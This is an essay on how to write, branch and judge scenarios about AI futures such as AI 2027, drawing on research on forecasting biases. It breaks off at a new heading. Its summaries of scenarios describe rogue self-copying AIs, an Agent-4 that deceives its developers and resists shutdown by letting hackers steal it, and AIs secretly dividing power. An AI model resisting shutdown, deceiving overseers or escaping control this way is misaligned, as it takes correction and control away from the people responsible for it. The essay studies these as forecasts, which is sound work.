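Someone who dislikes a scenario can write a new one, or keep most of it and change the part they dispute. Changing just that part makes cruxes easier to find, provided the writer says exactly what changed, for the same reason that it helps to change one assumption at a time when choosing futures.

Two scenarios based on AI 2027 do this fairly well. Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) introduces "rogue" AIs, which copy themselves from computer to computer without human oversight. Steven Veld wrote the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) with help from Kokotajlo and Lifland.

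| | Ånestrand | Veld |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions changed | Somebody publishes an AI that can copy itself; Agent-4 escapes when it learns that OpenBrain plans to shut it down | Two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain; Agent-4 resists being shut down |
| Point of departure | Mid-2026, then October 2027 | January 2027, then September 2027 |
| Ending | Two politically balanced "half-worlds" share power under a treaty | A treaty on AI, under which the AIs secretly divide up space and humans keep a quarter |
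| What the result reveals | AI 2027 needs powerful AI to stay inside a few companies | The slowdown ending needs Agent-4 to accept its shutdown |

Before writing his own story, Ånestrand compared the assumptions in existing stories about rogue AIs. He says in his post *What if Agent 4 breaks out* that he wasn't trying to decide which was most plausible. His story has about 100,000 rogue AIs by November 2026. About 70% of them are trying to earn money, often for the people who released them, and another 20% are fighting cyberwars for governments. Only 3% have destructive goals.

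The effects build up through ordinary motives. In early 2027 the US sends Agent-2, then OpenBrain's best model, to carry out cyberattacks on its own. Some copies rent computers from cloud companies, and someone at one of these companies notices. Reporting it would probably mean losing the computers to the authorities without compensation, so they copy Agent-2 and sell access to it. Soon anyone with enough computing power can run it, and OpenBrain's competitors are only two months behind. OpenBrain has little left to protect, so it releases Agent-2 itself in April. Readers who reject this story can say where it goes wrong, for example that the government would never let Agent-2 loose, or that the cloud company would call the police.

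Ånestrand also reports some of the same indicators as AI 2027, so readers can compare the two worlds. In April 2027, OpenBrain's net approval rating is -32% in his story and -28% in the original, and 8% of Americans consider AI the country's most pressing problem, compared with 5%. These differences seem small for a world with a million rogue AIs and protests of more than 50,000 people. Perhaps he underestimated the public reaction, but readers can dispute his estimate because he gave specific numbers.

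His ending also depends on the constant crises making the US and China cooperate earlier and more sincerely than in AI 2027. Somebody could accept everything in his story about rogue AIs and still expect the crises to make the two governments more suspicious of each other. Another branch could test this with the same crises but no cooperation.

Veld is clearer about what he changed. He calls the close competition and the resistance of Agent-4 his two main "independent variables", and keeps the dates of AI 2027 because changing too much at once would "muddy the analysis". He also lists three smaller changes: alignment is slightly easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and AIs are better at persuading people.

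In Veld's story, close competition makes companies release their AIs to the public sooner. One of them removes a safety check from hospital software, and four patients die. People are already angry about unemployment, so when the memo about Agent-4 leaks, the government reacts strongly and gives most of OpenBrain's computing power to a rival, Elaris Labs, whose AI is mostly aligned. The new company uses a fifth of its computing power for safety work, up from 3% at OpenBrain. Veld concludes that competition may have a good side, since early releases alert the public and several companies are more likely than one to produce an aligned AI.

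That conclusion depends partly on one of the smaller changes. Veld says that Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team, so a reader can't tell whether competition would help if alignment were as hard as the rest of the team thinks. He also changed both main variables in the same story, which mixes their effects together. Two shorter stories, each changing one variable, would show how much each matters. Veld does explain how each event leads to the next, so readers can work out some of this themselves.

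Max Harms's reply for MIRI is much harder to use in this way. Compared with AI 2027, he expects worse information security, less "waking up" to what AI can do, less concern for safety, more rogue agents, and more confusion and anger over whether AIs are people. He also expects slightly slower progress because of bottlenecks. If a story changed all six and ended differently, nobody could tell which change had caused the different ending.

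Harms was going through AI 2027 section by section and saying what he expected, so this isn't a mistake. The future may well differ from AI 2027 in all six ways. But a group looking for cruxes should ask him which of the six would most change his view of the outcome if he were wrong about it, and write that branch first.

### Checking a draft before it circulates

Before sending a scenario to opponents, its writers should check that it has:

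- Dates and numbers on the important claims. "Rogue AIs become common" can survive almost any future, but Ånestrand's 100,000 by November 2026 can turn out to be wrong.
- A list of assumptions at the beginning, including the ones that seem minor to the writers. Veld's optimism about alignment seemed minor too.
- One statement of confidence that all the authors accept. The AI 2027 website called the story a best guess, while in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* Scott Alexander described it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The next section explains how the most likely date and the median can differ.
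- A marked branch point, with a note on what else has to be true for each ending to happen. It also helps to mark where the writers' own confidence drops, as the AI 2027 team does when it starts its exercises in April 2027.
- A reason for each step that makes sense to the person or AI taking it, given what they know at the time.

A draft that passes all of these checks can still have serious faults. A common one is that too little happens. Lifland gives the example of a shocking event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome for each month will never include it, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%, if the months are independent. Lifland thinks AI 2027 should perhaps have included more such events, though he knows that critics would have attacked each one as unlikely. Writers can answer this criticism by saying that an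 event stands for a whole class of surprises.

Another fault is choosing a continuation because it's easy to write. Late in Veld's story, the treaty could hold, or it could fall apart and lead to a world war in which the AIs try to take over. Veld says it's hard to tell which is more likely, and he chose the treaty largely because it was easier to model. It's good that he admits this, since readers might otherwise take the peaceful ending as his judgement of the odds. It would be better to say so at that point in the story than in a footnote.

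A more serious fault is a branch that works only because somebody behaves stupidly. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research and has been deceiving its developers, but it lets them shut it down without a fight. Kokotajlo admits this flaw in a comment on Veld's story for the AI Futures Project, saying that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when realistically it would probably find some way to resist. Veld's version of Agent-4 foresees the danger and lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it, because escaping alone would leave it with little computing power and no alibi or allies.

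Writers can look for this fault by going through the story once for each important actor and asking what that actor would do to win. Tabletop exercises do this with real people playing the actors. Kokotajlo thought the sudden treaty in Veld's story was a bit too fast and too optimistic, but took it seriously because similar things happen quite often in his team's games. The games are limited evidence, since no player can think like a superhuman AI, and people playing presidents for an afternoon may be more willing to compromise than real presidents.

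People also disagree about what counts as stupid. One reader of Veld's story thought it made the public and the government far too competent. In the story, the four hospital deaths help push Congress into passing a long-debated law on AI. The reader guessed that an AI would have to kill about 10,000 people by accident to cause such a change, and that the government would probably choose the wrong policy even then. Veld and this reader disagree about how governments respond to warnings, and the disagreement came to light because Veld had described a specific accident.

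## How one detailed story distorts judgements of probability

Dates, numbers and motives make a scenario easy to dispute. Each one also makes the scenario less likely to come true, but many make it easier to believe.

Adding a detail to a story can't make it more probable. Every future with both a stock-market crash and mass layoffs in 2028 is a future with a crash that year, so the two together can't be more likely than the crash alone. This is the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(B). People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone.

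### Why a cause makes an event seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether more than 3,000 people followed the rule that adding a detail to a description can't make it more likely to be true. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. When 142 undergraduates were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Linda sounds like a feminist, and the students seem to have judged how well each description fitted her instead of how likely it was.

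Scenarios depend more on causes than on resemblance, and a plausible cause can also make a combination of events seem more likely than one of them alone. The two psychologists described a man chosen at random from a health survey. Of 115 students, 58% thought it more likely that he'd had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he'd had a heart attack. When the statement about age concerned a second, unrelated man, the figure fell to 29%. The second man was just as likely to be over 55, but his age couldn't explain the first man's heart attack. In another problem, students thought it more likely that a suspect had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police" than that he had killed an employee at all. Specifying that motive excludes killings for revenge or in self-defence, so it can only lower the probability.

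Tversky and Kahneman then tested forecasts by questioning 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios at work. One group estimated the chance that the US and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The average answers appear below, along with those to a second question put to the forecasters and one put to students. The averages are geometric means, which keep a few high answers from dominating.

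| Event in 1983 | Event alone | Event with a possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations (forecasters) | 0.14% | 0.47%, with an invasion of Poland |
| US oil consumption falls 30% (forecasters) | 0.22% | 0.36%, with a dramatic rise in oil prices |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people (students) | 2.2% | 3.1%, with a Californian earthquake causing it |

One reasonable objection to this experiment is that no forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The question about Poland may have reminded people of a path to a diplomatic break that the other group had overlooked. If so, the 0.14% estimate was too low, and the detail helped people judge the probability.

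The two averages still can't both be right, but the objection helps distinguish learning from error. Readers who raise their estimate of a scenario's ending after finishing it may have learned something, but they are mistaken if they think the whole scenario is more likely than its ending. Checking for this mistake requires asking the same reader for both probabilities, and the Linda problem suggests that many people would still rate the whole scenario as more likely.

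### Imagining an event

Readers also picture the events in a story, which may affect their probability estimates even if they learn nothing. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) studied 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning then thought a Carter victory more likely than those who imagined Gerald Ford winning did. Earlier researchers had found that explaining an event makes it seem more likely, and attributed this to the causal links people build. Carroll thought ease of imagining was enough to produce the effect, because people treat whatever comes to mind easily as probable.

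Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked people to imagine winning a contest or being arrested for a crime. Afterwards, people believed more strongly that the event they had imagined could happen to them. In the same research, homeowners who had imagined enjoying cable television were later more likely to subscribe to it.

Later experiments with other events have also found that imagining an event makes it seem more likely, and that imagining it repeatedly strengthens the effect. Most of these tested the same idea in new ways rather than closely repeating the earlier experiments. The effect can also reverse. In a 1985 study by Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, students who tried to imagine a disease with vague, hard-to-picture symptoms judged themselves less likely to catch it. So imagining an event easily probably raises estimates of its likelihood a little, but we can't assume that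 a long scenario raises them by any particular amount, and a muddled one might lower them.

### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous steps have happened. Readers will find each step plausible, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. For the whole scenario to have a 50% chance, each step would need a chance of about 93%.

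Tversky and Kahneman explain why people underestimate the chance that a plan will fail. Success is a single chain of likely steps, which makes a good story. The plan can also fail in dozens of ways, but each is unlikely and none makes a good story on its own.

Critics of scenarios can misuse the same arithmetic. Each 80% has to be the chance of a step given that the earlier ones happened. Someone might think AI has only a 40% chance of automating AI research by 2030, but a much higher chance if AI has already taken over most programming. Using the 40% in the multiplication would make the story look less likely than they think it is. The 11% covers only this one path to the ending. If the same ending would happen in 30% of the futures where some step fails, the ending's total probability is about 38%. A critic who multiplies out the steps of AI 2027 and concludes that an AI takeover is nearly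 impossible has left out the other ways it could happen.

### Three shocks at 30%

The AI 2027 team encountered this problem within weeks of publishing. The writer Yitzi based "An Optimistic 2027 Timeline" on their scenario, but in this version a stock-market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest slow the growth of computing power. The intelligence explosion, a period in which AIs rapidly improve AI, is delayed until the next decade.

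The AI Futures Project replied that this could well happen. It supposed that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each had a 30% chance. As with the rare monthly event that Lifland described, none of them would make it into the scenario, even though at least one of them would probably happen. If the three are independent, the full breakdown is:

| Shocks that happen | Probability |
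|---|---|
| None | 34.3% |
| Exactly one | 44.1% (14.7% for each of the three) |
| Exactly two | 18.9% (6.3% for each pair) |
| All three | 2.7% |

The most likely single story has none of the three shocks, and no other combination reaches 15%. That story is still probably wrong, because there is a 66% chance of at least one shock. Yitzi's story, which has all three, is about 13 times less likely than the story with none. Most futures have one or two shocks, and the average across all futures is 0.9.

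Independence is a generous assumption, because a war over Taiwan would probably crash the markets. When shocks tend to arrive together, futures with none of them and futures with all of them both become more likely. If the three always came together, the chance of at least one would be only 30%, so the team's "more likely than not" holds only if they are at least fairly independent. In Yitzi's defense, the main conclusion, a later intelligence explosion, may need only one or two of the shocks.

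### Why the most likely year came before the median

Shocks like these mostly cause delays, so a team's most likely year can come before its median. Suppose strong AGI would arrive in 2027 without any shocks, and that a crash would delay it by one year, unrest by two and a war by four. (These delays are invented, and they add up if several shocks happen.) The most likely year is then 2027, with a probability of 34%, although AGI would probably arrive later. Another 15% falls in 2028, which brings the total to 49%, so the median is 2029.

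AI 2027 is named for the year its team considered likeliest for an intelligence explosion, but the team's median forecasts were later. Few readers seem to have noticed. When the team invited skeptics to bet against it, most of the offers were bets on whether the explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. Those bets would have made sense if the team had firmly forecast the date. Since it hadn't, it asked instead for bets on what would follow if the explosion did come in those years.

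The confusion grew as the team's views changed. By the time of their joint essay in Asterisk, their medians for strong AGI had each moved two to four years later, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2035 for Lifland and 2033 for Larsen. The three also agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029. A reader who had taken 2027 as the forecast would think the dates had moved by three to eight years.

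### The Citrini memo

The best-documented example from outside the AI safety world is *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a piece of financial fiction that Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published on 22 February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, has fallen 38% from its peak.

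The story is a chain of causes. AI coding tools let companies build software they used to buy. Software firms lose revenue, lay off staff and spend the savings on AI. Other firms do the same, and well-paid workers who lose their jobs stop spending, so firms cut more. Loans to software companies go bad, the losses reach life insurers, and the memo ends with concern about the $13 trillion mortgage market.

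The memo is full of the kind of detail that Tversky and Kahneman studied. Its invented headlines have dates and the names of real news agencies. In the story, Zendesk, a real software company that private equity firms bought in 2022, defaults on its debt in September 2027, and a laid-off product manager goes from earning $180,000 a year to $45,000 driving for Uber. The authors call it "a scenario, not a prediction" in the preface and say they are certain that some of it won't happen, but they give no probability for the whole story or for any step.

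On the Monday after publication, the Dow Jones index fell 821.9 points, or 1.7%, and the S&P 500 fell 1%, according to City AM's *Citrini Research report rattles markets as AI fears deepen tech sell-off*. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

The memo was only partly responsible for the sell-off. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the losses were mainly in the sectors the memo described, and Small's *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (2026) notes that American Express, KKR and Blackstone fell after Citrini had named them. But investors were also worried about new tariffs. IBM, which the memo doesn't mention, fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, after the AI company Anthropic announced a tool for COBOL, an old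 programming language that runs on many IBM machines. Pablo Piovano, in FXStreet's *The Citrini report*, blames the market's crowded bets on AI, which left investors ready to take profits at any credible bad story.

Even if the memo had caused the entire fall, investors need not have believed it. If they thought the crisis would cut the S&P 500 by a third, raising the crisis's probability by three percentage points would justify a fall of about 1%. That increase could be an overreaction to a vivid story or a sensible response to a risk they had neglected. Nobody asked investors for their probabilities before and after they read the memo, so we can't tell which it was.

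The replies are better evidence. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of jobs "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical scenario. Citrini had claimed no such certainty, but it hadn't given a probability, and Flight treated the scenario as if it had been given one close to 100%. Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, gave a probability only after the fall. It was 10–15%, according to a published summary of the Odd Lots podcast interview *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026).

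That number can only apply to a broad class of futures in which AI causes a severe slump in roughly this way. If such a slump takes six steps, each step needs about a 70% chance, given the ones before it, for the total to reach that number. The exact story, with Zendesk defaulting in September 2027 and unemployment at 10.2%, is far less likely.

### What the detail reveals

If van Geelen had announced a 10–15% chance of an AI slump without the story, nobody would have sold shares because of it, but Flight would also have had very little to argue with. Because the memo listed its steps, Flight could dispute them one at a time. He pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier and that daily use of generative AI at work was stable. He also argued that computing would become more expensive as demand grew, until people were cheaper for some tasks.

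Flight's most useful objection was to a step that Citrini had not spelled out. For the spiral to continue, income from work would have to collapse, and the owners of capital would have to spend none of their growing profits. Flight called this historically false. Robert Armstrong, a *Financial Times* columnist who had also criticised the memo, then added some support for the step. Paul Kedrosky, a technology analyst, had written to him about the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person rose while wages stagnated. Analysts at the Bank of America Institute had also recently found American profits gaining ground on wages. A single percentage would have hidden that a good part of the argument was about who receives the gains from AI and how much of them they spend, which economists can measure.

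Tversky and Kahneman defend scenarios on similar grounds, though they call them highly misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. Scenarios stimulate the imagination and can establish that an outcome is possible. They also point out that a good forecast has to risk being wrong. "Inflation will be between 6% and 9%" is less likely to be right than "between 3% and 12%", but it may be more useful. Similarly, each date in a scenario makes it less likely to be right but may make it more useful. Including dates is reasonable as long as readers know that they lower the scenario's probability.

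### Numbers to put in the draft

Writers can remove much of the distortion before anyone else reads the story. The easiest step is for each author to write down a probability for the ending alone before inventing a path to it, then estimate it again after finishing the draft. If the estimate has gone up, they should be able to name which part of the story gave them new information. If they can't, the plot alone has probably persuaded them.

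Next they need to estimate the probability of the whole story, meaning all futures that share its main steps, and the probability of each step given the ones before it. The table shows invented estimates for a story like Citrini's, one set for a reader who roughly shares van Geelen's view and one for a reader who shares Flight's doubts.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Worried reader | Doubtful reader |
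|---|---|---|
| AI agents can do much of the work in offices | 70% | 60% |
| Firms use them to cut staff, not to produce more | 60% | 20% |
| Spending falls, and profits don't make up for it | 60% | 10% |
| Bad loans spread to insurers and mortgages | 50% | 50% |
| **All four** | **13%** | **0.6%** |

The two readers' overall estimates differ by a factor of about 21, but they nearly agree on what AI can do and on how a financial crisis spreads. Their largest disagreement is over spending, so they should look for a crux there. If the product of the steps' probabilities is far from the number a writer gave for the whole story, either could be wrong, and it is worth spending an hour to work out which. Writers should keep the steps few and broad, and remember that dividing an event into detailed cases can push its total probability up, a separate bias that the next section covers.

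Some evidence suggests that estimating the parts separately helps. In one version of the heart-attack problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Although the second group is part of the first, 65% of students gave it a higher figure. Only 31% made this mistake when they also had to estimate the share of men over 55. The figure was 25% when the question instead asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, and 11% with both changes.

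The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that biases of this kind can disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathises with Gigerenzer's wider programme but much less with his attempt to overturn the original findings. Counting helps on either account, so scenario writers can ask "out of 100 futures that start like this one, in how many does the next step happen?" However, nobody in these experiments was judging a long story about the future, and people kept misjudging Linda's case despite nearly every attempt to help them.

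Writers should also list the shocks they left out, with a rough probability for each and its likely effect on the ending. For AI 2027, stating a two-in-three chance of at least one major delay would have answered Yitzi in advance. Finally, writers should put the probabilities beside the headline date. Citrini's memo had a disclaimer in its preface, but Flight still attacked it as a confident forecast. "2027 (our most likely year; even odds by 2028 to 2031)" would have been a less catchy title, but much harder to misread.

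## What considering several futures does to a forecaster's judgement

The usual way to counter one persuasive story about the future is to consider a second. Someone who has just read AI 2027 could read an equally detailed account of a decade in which offices barely change, and the two might balance out. Psychologists have tested versions of this method for decades and found that a second future often corrects for the influence of the first, but only if people find it believable. Asking people for too many futures can make their judgement worse.

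### Explaining a second outcome

People who explain how something might happen tend to think it more likely afterwards. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, tested whether explaining a different outcome would undo this effect. In their first experiment, 307 students read about two firefighters, one successful and one not, and saw each one's answers to a test of risk-taking. The researchers had balanced the answers to show no link between taking risks and doing the job well.

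Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, and others why they might make worse ones. On a scale from 1 (a strong negative link) to 13 (a strong positive link), the first group averaged 10.1 and the second 5.9. Students who explained nothing averaged 8.2. Those who explained two different links averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, regardless of which two they explained or in what order.

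In the second experiment, 548 students predicted a game between two invented high-school football teams. Explaining a win for one team made students favour that team, and also explaining a win for the other team corrected this. More surprisingly, explaining a second win by the same team with a different margin corrected it too. Yet the facts these students remembered still leaned more towards that team than those remembered by students who had explained nothing. Hirt and Markman think a second explanation makes people notice that the outcome is less predictable than it seemed, and that people then consider other possibilities on their own.

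In the third experiment, during the 1993 baseball season, researchers asked 115 fans how likely the Montreal Expos were to win their seven-team division. Most first explained in writing how the Expos might win, and some then explained how another team might win.

| Explanations the fans wrote | Average probability of an Expos win |
|---|---|
| None | 46% |
| Expos | 69% |
| Expos, then St. Louis Cardinals | 45% |
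| Expos, then Chicago Cubs | 51% |
| Expos, then a team of their own choice | 45% |
| Expos, then Florida Marlins | 64% |

The Marlins were a new team that almost everybody expected to finish last. Explaining a Marlins win did not significantly correct the fans' judgement, and those fans also stayed more confident in their predictions about the Expos. The fans who explained a Cardinals or Cubs win also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, though nobody had asked them to write about that team.

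This matters for rival AI scenarios because an opponent's story often seems as implausible to the reader as a Marlins victory. Someone who expects strong AGI by 2028 may find it absurd that AI would never get much better than it is today, and reading a story about that could leave them just as sure of 2028. A story in which AGI arrives in 2035, after shortages of chips and electricity, would probably lower their confidence more. The best second scenario is therefore one the reader finds fairly plausible, which may not be the one furthest from their own view.

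Hirt and Markman compared people who wrote explanations with people who wrote none, but the second group may have been wrong too. Fans in that group gave the Expos a 46% chance and ranked the Phillies slightly higher. Giving the Phillies 46% as well would have left only 8% for the other five teams.

In *Reasons for Confidence* (1980), Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers and asked how likely their choice was to be right. People who first had to write down every reason they could think of for and against both answers were less overconfident. In a second experiment, writing a reason against their own answer also reduced people's overconfidence, but writing a reason for it did not.

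People seem to need a specific task like this, because general advice doesn't work well. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments with 150 participants in total, one on how people judge new evidence about a social issue and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Telling people to be unbiased didn't reduce their bias, but asking them to consider the opposite did. For new evidence, this meant asking themselves whether they would have rated a study just as highly if it had come out the other way. Someone reading a survey that finds slow adoption of AI could ask whether they would trust it as much if it had found rapid adoption.

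The technique also works on experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, in which a number somebody has just heard pulls their own estimate towards it. Experts who listed arguments against the number were less swayed by it.

### Asking for too many

Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that listing many alternatives can help less than listing a few. Their participants read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some learned who had won, and then listed either two or ten ways the other side could have won.

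In the first experiment, with 56 students, those who didn't know the result gave the side they were asked about a 55% chance. Students who knew the result and listed two ways gave the losing side 45%. Students who had to list ten gave it only 24%, although they had thought of nearly seven ways on average. The second experiment, with 79 students, asked about the side that had won:

| What the students did | Average probability for the winning side |
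|---|---|
| Didn't know the result | 48% |
| Knew the result, listed nothing | 58% |
| Knew the result, listed two alternatives | 54% |
| Knew the result, listed ten alternatives | 68% |

The students found listing ten alternatives much harder than listing two. Sanna and colleagues think the students took this difficulty as a sign that there were few ways the war could have gone differently. Listing two alternatives did little good in the second experiment either, since the difference between 58% and 54% was not statistically significant.

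These students were looking back at a war, whereas a forecaster looks ahead. But *Integrating Temporal Biases* (Sanna and Schwarz, 2004) reports a similar pattern among students before a real exam. Those who listed 12 ways to succeed were about as confident as those who listed three ways to fail, and those who listed 12 ways to fail were about as confident as those who listed three ways to succeed.

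The effect of listing alternative outcomes also depends on why people think the task is difficult. In *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, participants listed 4 or 12 ways that a college football game or the 2000 American presidential election could have turned out differently. Listing 12 increased hindsight bias, except among people who blamed the difficulty on their own lack of knowledge.

An organiser who wants ten alternative futures should therefore ask five people for two each. It would also help to tell them that most people find this hard, and that having nothing to write mainly reflects how little anyone knows about the 2030s.

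### Ranges, confidence and decisions

In all these experiments, people wrote a few sentences about one event, whereas scenario planners write or read several long stories. Researchers who study scenario planners have measured different things, which explains some of the apparent contradictions.

Suppose a forecaster says that 50% of American firms will use AI agents in 2030, and that the figure will almost certainly be between 30% and 70%. A scenario exercise might widen that range, change how sure the forecaster is that 50% is about right, or change a decision, such as whether to invest in a company that sells agents. These changes don't necessarily make the forecaster better calibrated. A well-calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges contain the true answer about 90% of the time, so widening the ranges improves calibration only if they were too narrow.

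In *Multiple Scenario Development*, Schoemaker (1993) studied business students who used scenarios to think about strategic questions they had chosen themselves. Afterwards they gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins and market share. Schoemaker thinks scenarios use one bias to counter another. Detailed stories make unlikely futures seem more likely, as in the conjunction fallacy, and this widens ranges that overconfidence had made too narrow. He may well be right, but the two errors needn't be the same size, and the study had no control group.

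In *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (Kuhn and Sniezek, 1996), psychology students forecast quantities such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate 50 years ahead. Those who used one or more scenarios seem to have been more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

The two results may not conflict. Schoemaker measured ranges, while the other study found a rise in confidence in a single best guess. More information can both widen the ranges and raise that confidence, because readers learn of more possible values and also feel that they understand the subject better. The business students also worked on questions they knew well, whereas probably few of the psychology students had thought much about murder rates in the 2040s. We can't tell from either result whether the forecasts improved, and nobody can score the five-decade ones until about 2046.

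Scenarios may also help people make decisions. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) reports an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on whether the same options are described as gains or losses. It also improved decision quality, as rated by the students themselves, more than traditional strategy tools did.

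The best evidence on experts comes from *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014), which describes three one-day workshops in which American agencies were choosing roads, railways, ports and similar projects for the next 30 years. The experts, who included company executives and government planners, each read one scenario beforehand. They spent the morning discussing it with others who had read the same one, then voted on which projects would be useful or wasteful in that future. After lunch, everyone heard about all the scenarios.

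The experts changed many of their judgements without becoming more or less confident on average. At an ocean port, they changed 69% of their judgements over the day, but their average confidence was 81% both before and after. At a state transport department, they changed 55% of their judgements, and the spread of confidence stayed about the same.

The morning sessions are good evidence that considering a single scenario pulls people's judgement towards it. The researchers assigned scenarios at random within each type of organisation, so nobody chose one that suited their views. When experts at the port changed their minds about a project, 63% of the changes were in its favour if it was useful in their scenario, and 69% were against it if it was wasteful. The article doesn't test whether hearing about the other scenarios in the afternoon reversed this effect.

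The most confident experts changed their judgements least. Experts in both workshops changed about 36% of the judgements they had been certain of, while those at the state department changed about 70% of their less certain ones. Part of this gap comes from the measure itself, because an expert who is already certain can't become more certain. It still suggests that the leading figures in the AI dispute, who tend to be sure of their views, will be less likely than their readers to change their minds.

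The third workshop, at a federal agency, was about flexibility. The share of the experts' recommendations that committed to specific projects fell from 65% before the exercise to 50% afterwards, and support for one of the more flexible strategies rose from 12% to 23%. This is probably the most useful effect for planners, who want to avoid depending on one future. But none of the three workshops had a control group, so a day of talking to colleagues might have had the same effect without any scenarios.

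Seeing two scenarios together can also distort how people judge each one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock-market index, assuming a best-case or worst-case scenario came true. Their forecasts for one scenario depended on whether they had also seen the opposite one, even though describing a slump doesn't change what would happen in a boom. A reader who sees AI 2027 beside a story of slow adoption may think both worlds are more extreme than their authors intended.

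### Why the probabilities add up to more than 100%

A second story can reduce belief in the first, but a whole set of detailed stories can also raise belief in all of them at once. Amos Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler explained why in 1994 with support theory. They proposed that people judge the probability of an event by comparing the support for it, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind, with the support for the alternative:

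P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The key assumption is that support for an event depends on how it is described. "Dying of heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" brings more evidence to mind than "dying of natural causes", although they mean the same thing. When Tversky and Koehler asked students how likely death from natural causes was, the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages added up to 73%. This is called the unpacking effect.

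In an invented example about AI, a forecaster first compares a catastrophe with no catastrophe, and then considers six detailed futures one by one. For simplicity, assume that exactly one of the six will happen.

| Future | Support for it | Support for "anything else" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophe** | 2 | 8 | 20% |
| **No catastrophe** | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| **Total for the two broad futures** | | | **100%** |
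| Catastrophe: an AI seizes power | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Catastrophe: a state loses control of an AI weapon | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Catastrophe: people hand over control bit by bit | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| No catastrophe: AI progress stalls | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| No catastrophe: AI improves but spreads slowly | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| No catastrophe: AI transforms the economy safely | 3 | 7 | 30% |
| **Total for the six detailed futures** | | | **140%** |

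The total is too high because the forecaster considers each future in detail in turn, while lumping the other five together as "anything else". Someone who considered only the three catastrophes in detail would go from 20% to 30% without learning any new facts.

Some of the increase could still be justified if the list reminds the forecaster of a path they had overlooked, as Tversky and Kahneman's question about Poland did. A total of 140% means that some of the numbers are too high, but it doesn't show which ones.

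### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected political forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found the same problem among professionals. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he divides the experts into hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. The foxes made better forecasts. Tetlock hoped that scenario exercises would help by opening people's minds, especially the hedgehogs'.

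He tried the exercises on the futures of Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and Japan. Participants gave probabilities to a few broad possibilities that covered every outcome. They also imagined how more detailed versions of these possibilities could come about, and gave probabilities to those. The probabilities for the detailed versions added up to well over 100%.

The exercises most affected the foxes, who had been the best forecasters. They could see how almost any of the scenarios might happen, so they gave too much probability to too many of them, and their forecasts became less accurate. The exercises did little for the hedgehogs, whom Tetlock most wanted to help, largely because they rejected stories that didn't fit their big idea.

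Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow found something similar when experts looked back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. For different days of the crisis, the experts estimated the probability of a peaceful ending and of a more violent one. Those who first considered the violent endings in detail gave pairs of estimates that added up to more than 100%, and the effect was again strongest among the more open-minded experts.

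This is a problem for anyone who organises an exchange of rival AI scenarios, because the exercise is most likely to distort the probabilities of the participants who take their opponents' scenarios most seriously. If they leave more worried or more relaxed, the organiser can't tell whether they heard a good argument or were swayed just by imagining the scenarios. Participants who don't change their minds aren't necessarily thinking more clearly.

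### How many futures, and who should write them

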